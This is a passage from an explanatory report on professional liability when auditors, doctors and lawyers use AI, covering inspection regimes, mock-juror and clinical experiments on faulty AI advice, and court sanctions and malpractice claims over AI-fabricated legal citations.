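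The lack of fines is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Firms have only recently begun to use generative AI for more than administrative work, and inspection is slow. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, for instance, covers inspections from 2023 to 2025, which examined accounts for financial years that ended as early as June 2022. Serious mistakes in a 2026 audit might not become public for several years.

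Poor records can be a deficiency even if the AI tool was right. A court would have no reason to consider those records unless the accounts were wrong and someone entitled to sue had suffered a loss. An inspector, however, can find that an auditor gathered too little evidence even when the accounts are correct, and can require the firm to improve before the same weakness causes it to miss a fraud.

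Inspectors can also compare audits. Suppose a tool misses the same kind of side agreement at 40 companies, and only one collapses. A court would see one failed audit and might reasonably conclude that the team had been unlucky or careless. An inspector who read ten of the 40 files and the central test records could discover that the tool had caused the failures. The inspector could then ask how the firm had certified the tool, without having to show that better certification would have prevented any particular loss.

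Inspection depends on the firm keeping honest and reasonably full records. An inspector cannot easily tell whether an auditor thought carefully about a warning or dismissed it in two seconds and wrote a plausible explanation afterwards. Demanding more paperwork could discourage firms from using AI. CalCPA reports that one PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors might ask for so much documentation of AI models that manual sampling becomes cheaper to defend.

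Confidentiality also limits what the rest of the profession learns. The FRC reports on individual audits privately to the firm and the chair of the company's audit committee, and publishes only anonymised findings. American law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. Two firms that bought the same AI tool could therefore be dealing with the same fault without knowing that they share it. Regulators could publish faults by product without identifying the firm or its client, though they might need a change in the law.

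## Experiments on jurors' judgments and on professionals' checking of AI output

Outside the auditing profession, there are few inspections to show how professionals use AI, and most malpractice claims settle privately or take years to reach a verdict. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments. In some, members of the public act as jurors and judge a professional who followed or overruled an AI. In others, professionals receive faulty AI output and researchers measure how often it misleads them.

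### Following or rejecting a recommended dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first experiment on how jurors might judge a doctor who used AI. In March 2020, 1,356 American adults who passed the comprehension checks read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. Each participant read one of the four resulting stories, in all of which the treatment harmed the patient, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

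Participants were fairly lenient towards doctors who followed unorthodox AI advice, which legal scholars had warned malpractice law would discourage. They rated the doctor who accepted the AI's nonstandard dose slightly above the one who rejected it in favour of standard care. They judged most harshly the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation, and so went against both ordinary practice and the AI. Tobia and colleagues checked whether the averages concealed two groups, one favouring standard care and the other favouring the AI's advice. The ratings clustered around a single peak in each condition, so most people seem to have given some weight to both.

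Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often decides the case. Their final samples were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians from four university hospitals. The physicians imagined being the court's expert, and everyone else imagined being a juror. All participants learned that the treatment had definitely caused the harm, so they judged only the doctor's conduct. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the data date from 2023 and 2024.

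| AI recommended | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

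In all three new samples, participants rated a doctor who accepted standard advice more favorably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated the doctor about the same for accepting or rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues call these two ratings statistically equivalent, but their test was generous because they counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. In the American sample, that is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice that they treat as a real effect.

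Based on the confidence intervals, the true difference among Americans probably lies between 0.1 points in favour of rejecting the nonstandard dose and 0.36 points in favour of accepting it, which is small either way. Among the German physicians, it could be as much as 0.67 points in favour of accepting it, so court experts may prefer doctors who follow the AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American results as a replication, and the four ratings fall in the same order as in 2020. But rejecting standard advice lowered ratings by 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in 2020. The survey supplier and the wording of the question had changed, so it is hard to tell whether people had become less impressed by AI.

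These results are more favorable to doctors who follow unorthodox AI advice than the legal analysis of the migraine patient, in which such a doctor is probably liable. Part of the difference may come from the lack of expert testimony in the experiments. Without such testimony, a judge could dismiss a claim over the standard dose before any juror heard it. The participants also rated reasonableness but did not return verdicts. Every average in the 2023–24 samples is above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many of these doctors would have won.

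### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues found a much larger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes their 2025 experiment, in which more than 1,300 adults considered lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a missed abnormality in a patient's chest delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some of them also read how often the AI was wrong.

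In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly 75% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed. Only a third did when the AI had missed it and participants knew how often scans it cleared turned out to be abnormal. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicted it once they learn that it doesn't.

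A radiologist who overruled a correct warning would want the jury to know how often the tool's warnings are false. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 emergency scans, of which 300 show a bleed. If it catches 95% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the normal scans, it raises 285 correct alarms and 970 false ones. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged this patient may think the radiologist ignored a near-certain diagnosis, even though more than three-quarters of the tool's flags are wrong. Hospitals therefore have both a legal and a medical reason to record how their tools perform on their own patients.

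How a radiologist uses the AI also affects whether people side with the patient. In the same group's 2026 experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the brain bleed, which the AI correctly flagged and the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read.

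This is a little odd, because the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice. Perhaps the first reading convinced people that the radiologist had thought independently, but the experiment did not test this explanation. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the share siding with the patient after a double read was about the same as in the earlier experiment without AI. Nobody yet knows whether a second read would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

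The chemotherapy and radiology experiments varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether it is risky to overrule an AI. Tacconelli and colleagues varied the treatment. A doctor who rejected the AI's unusual dose gave the standard one, which is defensible even if the patient does badly. Bernstein and colleagues varied whether the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. The participants knew that the bleed was there, and no accepted practice allows a radiologist to overlook one. The results are consistent if people hold a correct AI recommendation against a doctor who has no other justification. The doctor who rejected the standard dose also had no other justification and received the lowest rating in every sample.

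None of these participants heard an expert witness or deliberated with other jurors. In a real trial, a defence expert could explain why the bleed was hard to see and what the false-alarm rate means, and deliberation might change some minds. The 75% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often patients would win. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, since everyone in an experiment faced the same artificial setting.

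The incentive they imply is still worrying. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, argues in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists are under pressure not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. In the example above, a radiologist who accepted every flag to be safe would report a bleed in 970 people who did not have one. Some might be stroke patients who then missed out on t-PA, a drug doctors withhold when they suspect bleeding.

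### Auditors and lawyers before a jury

Mock jurors seem to like AI in some parts of an audit and distrust it in others. *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data* describes an experiment about a failed audit in which the auditor either had or had not approved the company's internal controls. When the auditor had approved them, jurors found more negligence if the auditor had tested traditional samples than if they had used data analytics. The jurors took data analytics as a sign of a better audit. This should reassure auditors who fear that scanning a whole ledger will only create a record of the warnings they dismissed.

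That record can still hurt auditors, depending on whether they or an AI chose which warnings to pursue. Analytics software often flags more exceptions than an audit team can investigate. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when an AI, rather than members of the team, picked the exceptions to follow up. Jurors might also judge a firm more negligent if it used AI to select contracts for testing, as in the FRC's example.

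*Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* reports two other experiments, in which an apparent conflict of interest hurt an audit firm's case less when AI rather than a human auditor had carried out the procedures. Jurors may trust a machine to be impartial but want a person to decide what is important, which could explain the mixed results.

There seems to be no equivalent experiment on legal malpractice. The closest is *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, in which people judge how responsible an AI and a human reviewer are for a flawed legal recommendation. That is a different question from whether a solicitor was negligent. The lack of evidence matters most for plausible but bad advice, where a client would have to persuade a court that a careful lawyer would have noticed the problem.

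### Doctors who receive faulty advice

If people blame doctors for overruling an AI that was right, doctors need to be able to tell when it is wrong. The early evidence was discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

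Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

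Doctors given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

The average understates the effect of faulty advice, because the advice was sound in three of the six cases in the faulty set. If the doctors did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

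*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. This is a problem for medical bodies that want clinical AI to provide explanations, because an explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Citations look more promising, because a doctor can read the source and judge whether it supports the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical sources it cited. The physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their average accuracy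 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When the physician had initially been right and CORA was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Even so, the result raises doubts about a duty to verify, because the physicians had evaluated the sources, as a careful professional should, and then often gave up a correct answer.

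Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant made the doctors more accurate overall. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not, presumably because some cases mislead both doctors and AI. The difference of 17 points could be chance in a study this small. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

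Some doctors make the opposite mistake and give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one common measure of accuracy, yet its help did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, calls this automation neglect.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The comparison also did not test how doctors would respond if the chatbot were wrong.

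### Lawyers and auditors as checkers

No published trial seems to have tested whether practising lawyers catch errors planted in AI work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, covers studies of how often tools hallucinate, whose answers law professors prefer and how well AI systems verify citations. None of these studies measures how well lawyers check AI output.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes the closest substitute, a randomised trial with about 100 upper-level law students. Students who used AI to synthesise legal sources produced work that was 50% to 70% better than that of students who didn't, and they kept an advantage in the next task, which everyone did without AI. At the end, all the students used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. To avoid this, a student had to recognise when a fluent suggestion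 was worse than the original sentence. A partner reviewing a junior's AI-assisted draft has to make much the same judgement.

Lawyers could give some of the checking to another AI, but it may raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent that could search for sources caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. The two figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms.

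*From Process to Evidence* adds that AI checkers reliably found cases that did not exist, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. The checkers are therefore best at a task that a lawyer can do in minutes with a legal database, while catching the other errors still requires somebody to read the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to check, so lawyers may be least careful about these other errors.

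Encountering fabricated citations may lead people to check AI output more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of Indian law students in which those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who never had. However, the ratings were self-reported, and students who check more are also more likely to find fabrications.

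The available evidence on auditors concerns too little trust in AI. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) published an account of an experiment in which some experienced auditors discounted high-quality advice from a specialist who had used AI. As a result, they accepted more aggressive estimates from the company's management, whose figures they were supposed to question.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose experiments on a different danger, that automating part of auditors' work will make them less motivated and their later judgments worse. As with lawyers, there seems to be no trial of whether auditors catch errors planted in an AI tool's output, even though audit firms rely on human review as a safeguard.

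### When the AI does better alone

Professional rules generally assume that a person's review improves the result. Several trials that also scored the AI alone have cast doubt on this. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had their usual resources, and some were randomly given access to GPT-4 as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

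Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the doctors had not known how to use the AI. They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. They tested it in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, whom they reminded that the AI could be wrong. This worked better. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section. On either figure, the doctors who used the AI did not outscore it, though its lead over them was not significant.

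| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, calculated from the paper's counts |

The trial by Everett and colleagues also complicates the advice to read a scan twice. Mock jurors were kinder to a radiologist who formed a view before seeing the AI's, but doctors in the Everett trial who worked in that order scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The routine that looks best to a jury may therefore not be the most accurate. The AI's second opinion may not have been fully independent, because the doctor's answer seemed to influence it despite instructions to analyse the case separately. The trial used written cases in general medicine, and the order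 might matter differently in radiology.

The counts in the dermatology experiment imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. The physicians' final answers were correct in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right. Using CORA's answers instead would have produced 36 more correct ones.

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Accuracy after the review is *a + (1 − a)c − as*, so the review raises accuracy only if *(1 − a)c* is greater than *as*. In the dermatology experiment, *a* was 87.5%, *c* was 34% and *s* was 10%. The physicians would have had to spoil fewer than 5% of the correct answers for their review to raise accuracy. With the same *c* and an AI that was right 97% of the time, the limit would be about 1%.

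By the same formula, review helps when the AI is weaker. The dermatology questions came from public test sets that the model, a version of Llama 4, may have been trained on. On written-answer questions from newer case reports, Llama 4 with CORA's search system scored only 62%. If physicians corrected its wrong answers and spoiled its right ones at the same rates on these questions, their review would add about six points.

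All these trials used models that developers have since replaced with much better ones, so the value of *a* in practice has probably risen. How *c* has changed is less clear. The Pakistani researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations, and Dratsch and colleagues planted them in 30% of the later recommendations. A professional whose tool is wrong once in 200 cases gets little practice at catching errors and may stop looking for them.

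A reviewer who catches the few errors that would kill a patient may be worth having even if average accuracy falls slightly. But the effect on average accuracy does suggest that reviewing every case may be the wrong design. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases where its confidence is high and doctors should read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. Doctors would then have fewer chances to replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one, but some patients would get a reading that no doctor had checked, which is hard to defend under current professional rules.

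## Court sanctions, disciplinary cases and malpractice claims involving AI

Experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong answer from an AI, but judges' decisions show what happens when a lawyer files one in court. Since 2023, these decisions have provided more than 2,000 examples, typically citations to cases that do not exist. Much less is public about the mistakes that doctors and accountants make with AI, or that lawyers make with it outside court.

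### From fines to removal from the case

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to become widely known, lawyers representing a client in an injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions it had invented. Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included its full text.

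In November 2023 a disciplinary judge in Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the lawyer had discovered before a hearing that his citations were fake, kept quiet about it and then falsely blamed an intern.

The main English warning came in *Ayinde*, a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the claimant's lawyers had cited five fictitious cases, and that the solicitors called these "cosmetic errors". The judge could not establish that AI had invented the cases, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, meaning the expense their conduct had caused.

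In June 2025 the High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) together with another case. The judges decided that lawyers in the two cases should not face proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. But they told heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms to take practical steps to make sure everyone understood their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that courts will ask in future cases whether those leaders did so.

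An American judge went further the next month in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, filed two motions that cited five cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge Anna Manasco removed them from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she thought fabricating authority "demands substantially greater accountability than the reprimands and modest fines" that had become common. She did not penalise the firm. Legal AI Governance, an online collection of these cases, explains that Butler Snow had cooperated and that the three lawyers had broken its existing written policy, which required them to get approval for using AI and to verify its output.

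Judge Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases to cite. But the number of cases could rise because more lawyers were using AI, even if each of them had become more careful.

### Suspensions and disqualifications in 2026

Courts continued to impose small fines in 2026. In February the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 and sent its order to her state's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Nine days later the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined another lawyer $2,500. Chief Judge Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the lawyer's brief. The lawyer had filed the brief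 to contest a sanction against a colleague, whom a lower court had penalised for suing without investigating the facts. She first blamed public copies of the cases for the errors and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly.

The most detailed ruling so far is the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), which concerned two immigration lawyers in California. Unlicensed law graduates wrote their firm's briefs, and the lawyers admitted that they did not normally check the citations. One brief cited two cases that did not exist. When the lawyers noticed, they called the citations typographical errors and asked to substitute real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support the argument. At the hearing, one of the lawyers denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

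On 3 June the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from appearing before it for six months. For two years, everyone at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI in each filing. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, the Board of Immigration Appeals extended one lawyer's suspension to the immigration courts (Mullane, 2026). This extension probably matters more to an immigration practice than the original order.

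The Ninth Circuit judges stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. Lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, whether it came from AI or a person. The firm's ban on AI was therefore no excuse, although Judge Manasco had given Butler Snow credit for its policy. The two rulings are compatible if a policy can protect a firm but not the lawyer who signs the filing.

Five days after the Ninth Circuit ruled, a judge in Mississippi found invented citations in both sides' briefs in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that she removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her federal district for two years. Government lawyers have made similar mistakes. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge confirmed an opponent's complaint that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations. In England, a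 senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the *Guardian*, suggests the citation came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search, so a rule against chatbots might not have prevented the error.

Licensing bodies have also become more active. In April 2026 California's state bar charged two lawyers over fake or irrelevant citations, and a third accepted a short suspension, according to California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026). An Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. This may be the first Canadian suspension based partly on AI use, according to Mach's *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license* (2026).

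On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases. When asked for copies, she sent the trial court 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected other clients, two of whom had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute. The penalty for the fake cases was $7,500. She had paid none of what the courts had ordered by the time of her disciplinary hearing. She is close to what economists call a judgment-proof injurer, someone who cannot pay the damages they owe, but a suspension affects her whether or not she has money.

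In most of these cases, the lawyer made things worse by covering up the mistake. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both wrote that more candour would or might have brought a lighter sanction. This gives a lawyer who has filed a fake citation a strong reason to confess, but it gives other lawyers less reason to check their work, because a prompt apology may limit the penalty if they are caught. The disqualifications in Alabama and Mississippi do more to encourage checking, since those judges emphasised the false citations and the blind reliance on AI that led to them.

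### How common each penalty is

Vaquill analysed Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 recorded a sum of more than $1, and the median of those sums was $3,000. The sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. The largest was $110,204 in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which fake cases had been deleted from a document but the legal claims they supported remained.

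In the database, 116 entries were labeled as professional sanctions, some of which may also be among the 158. Vaquill does not say how many of the 116 were suspensions. At least 313 entries, more than half, recorded neither money nor a professional sanction. The database includes warnings and orders to explain a citation, so "sanctions cases" is a misleading name for the whole list.

| Consequence | Who imposes it | Examples | How common |
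|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or costs order | The court hearing the case | *Mata*, *Fletcher* | About 27% of American entries involving lawyers record a sum |
| Removal from the case | The court hearing the case | *Johnson*, *Withers* | Vaquill gives no separate figure |
| Referral to a licensing body | A court refers, and the licensing body decides whether to act | *Ayinde*, *Johnson* | Vaquill gives no separate figure |
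| Suspension | A licensing body, or a court for lawyers who appear before it | *LNU*, the Ohio case | Much rarer than court criticism, though often slower to arrive |
| Client lawsuit | The client sues, and the insurer usually responds | Mostly private | Insurers report an increase but have published few numbers |

Suspensions will probably become more common as disciplinary bodies decide more cases. The Ohio suspension came 13 months after the federal court's fine. Despite the 42 reports to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, only one of the 100 British entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) comes from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal.

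A lawyer who thinks only about fines has little reason to check citations. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake case, someone notices half of the fakes, and 27% of the lawyers caught are fined $3,000. The expected fine is about $20 per brief, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time is worth. Any deterrence must come mainly from the damage to a lawyer's reputation and the small risk of losing a case or a licence. Judge Manasco's conclusion about modest fines is therefore plausible, even though the number of cases does not prove it.

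### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, meaning content that an AI made up or got wrong. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

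A researcher tracking AI hallucinations in legal filings had recorded 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The latest breakdown, from October, covers 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 were American, partly because American court records are easier to search. People representing themselves accounted for 59% of the American cases and lawyers for 39%.

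Lee, an English barrister, classifies 64% of his 100 British entries as involving people representing themselves, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. His criteria are looser than Charlotin's because he includes suspected and disputed AI errors. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to make a victim's statement as "tear-jerking" as possible.

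Totals also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning about hallucinated citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw had put its own on 797. All three counts depend on somebody noticing the error and a judge writing about it.

The high share of people representing themselves limits what professional regulation can do, because no licensing body can discipline them and they have no professional insurance. If they are responsible for most hallucinations in court, stricter rules for lawyers will solve less than half of the problem.

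### Rising use and the missing error rate

*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) cites the 2026 Legal Industry Report, in which 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Vaquill counted 207 American cases involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. At an annual rate, the number of cases grew about 2.2-fold, as did the share of legal professionals who said they used generative AI.

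The figures cannot show that lawyers who use AI make mistakes as often as before. The survey does not distinguish lawyers who ask a chatbot to polish an email from those who draft every brief with one. The database includes only errors that courts discussed, often months after the filing, and judges may have become better at finding them.

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% contain a fake citation, and opponents or judges catch half of those. The courts record 100 cases. The next year lawyers file 25,000 such briefs, 1% contain a fake citation, and opponents or judges catch 80% of those. The courts record 200 cases, twice as many as the year before, even though the share of briefs with a fake citation has halved.

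In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the number of Charlotin's American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this rate misses errors nobody caught. The rate is also of little use to a judge assessing the risk in an AI-assisted brief, because the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used AI.

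The number of cases per quarter may have started to fall. Robert reports that Charlotin found 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. But Charlotin's database grew by about 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 he lists for the fourth quarter. Some of the additions therefore seem to be older decisions that he found late, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise. The fall from the first quarter to the third may be real but smaller than it looks.

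Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline. If he is right, the decline is little evidence of whether sanctions deter lawyers, because even a careless lawyer will file fewer fake cases with a more accurate tool. He does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse and that it now often took the form of false quotations from real cases. These are harder to spot than invented cases, so a fall in recorded cases could also mean that more errors are escaping notice.

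Researchers could measure the error rate by checking filings instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, only a fraction of which moderators and journals had caught. The same method would suit court filings because software can check whether a cited case exists.

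Such an audit could also test whether rules and sanctions deter fake citations. Researchers could compare filings in Florida and a neighbouring state before and after Florida's rule on citations took effect in June 2026. If one brief in 500 contained a fake citation, a sample of 20,000 would include about 40, enough to notice if the number later fell to 20 in Florida but not in the neighbouring state. The researchers would check every brief themselves, so the count would not depend on how vigilant judges were. A similar comparison could show whether lawyers in Judge Manasco's district became more careful after *Johnson v. Dunn*.

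### Claims by clients and patients

Unlike a sanction, which protects the court, a malpractice claim compensates the client. In the 2026 survey by EPIC, an insurance broker, seven of 13 insurers of American lawyers said that AI-related claims had risen over the past year. Eileen Garczynski of EPIC, quoted by Snape, said that insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but had not seen claims.

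The insurers' answers are good evidence that claims have begun, but they don't show how many there are or how much they cost. An insurer whose claims rose from zero to two counts the same as one whose claims rose from 50 to 500. With only 13 insurers, one or two different answers would also have changed the majority.

A lawyer can be fined for a fake citation even if the client has only a weak malpractice claim. The clients in *LNU*, for example, won their appeal despite the invented cases in their brief. A client who loses must prove that an honest brief would probably have won, which is difficult if the lawyer invented authorities because no real ones supported the argument. Clients whose lawyers are removed from a case have a more obvious loss, since they may have to pay new lawyers to learn the file.

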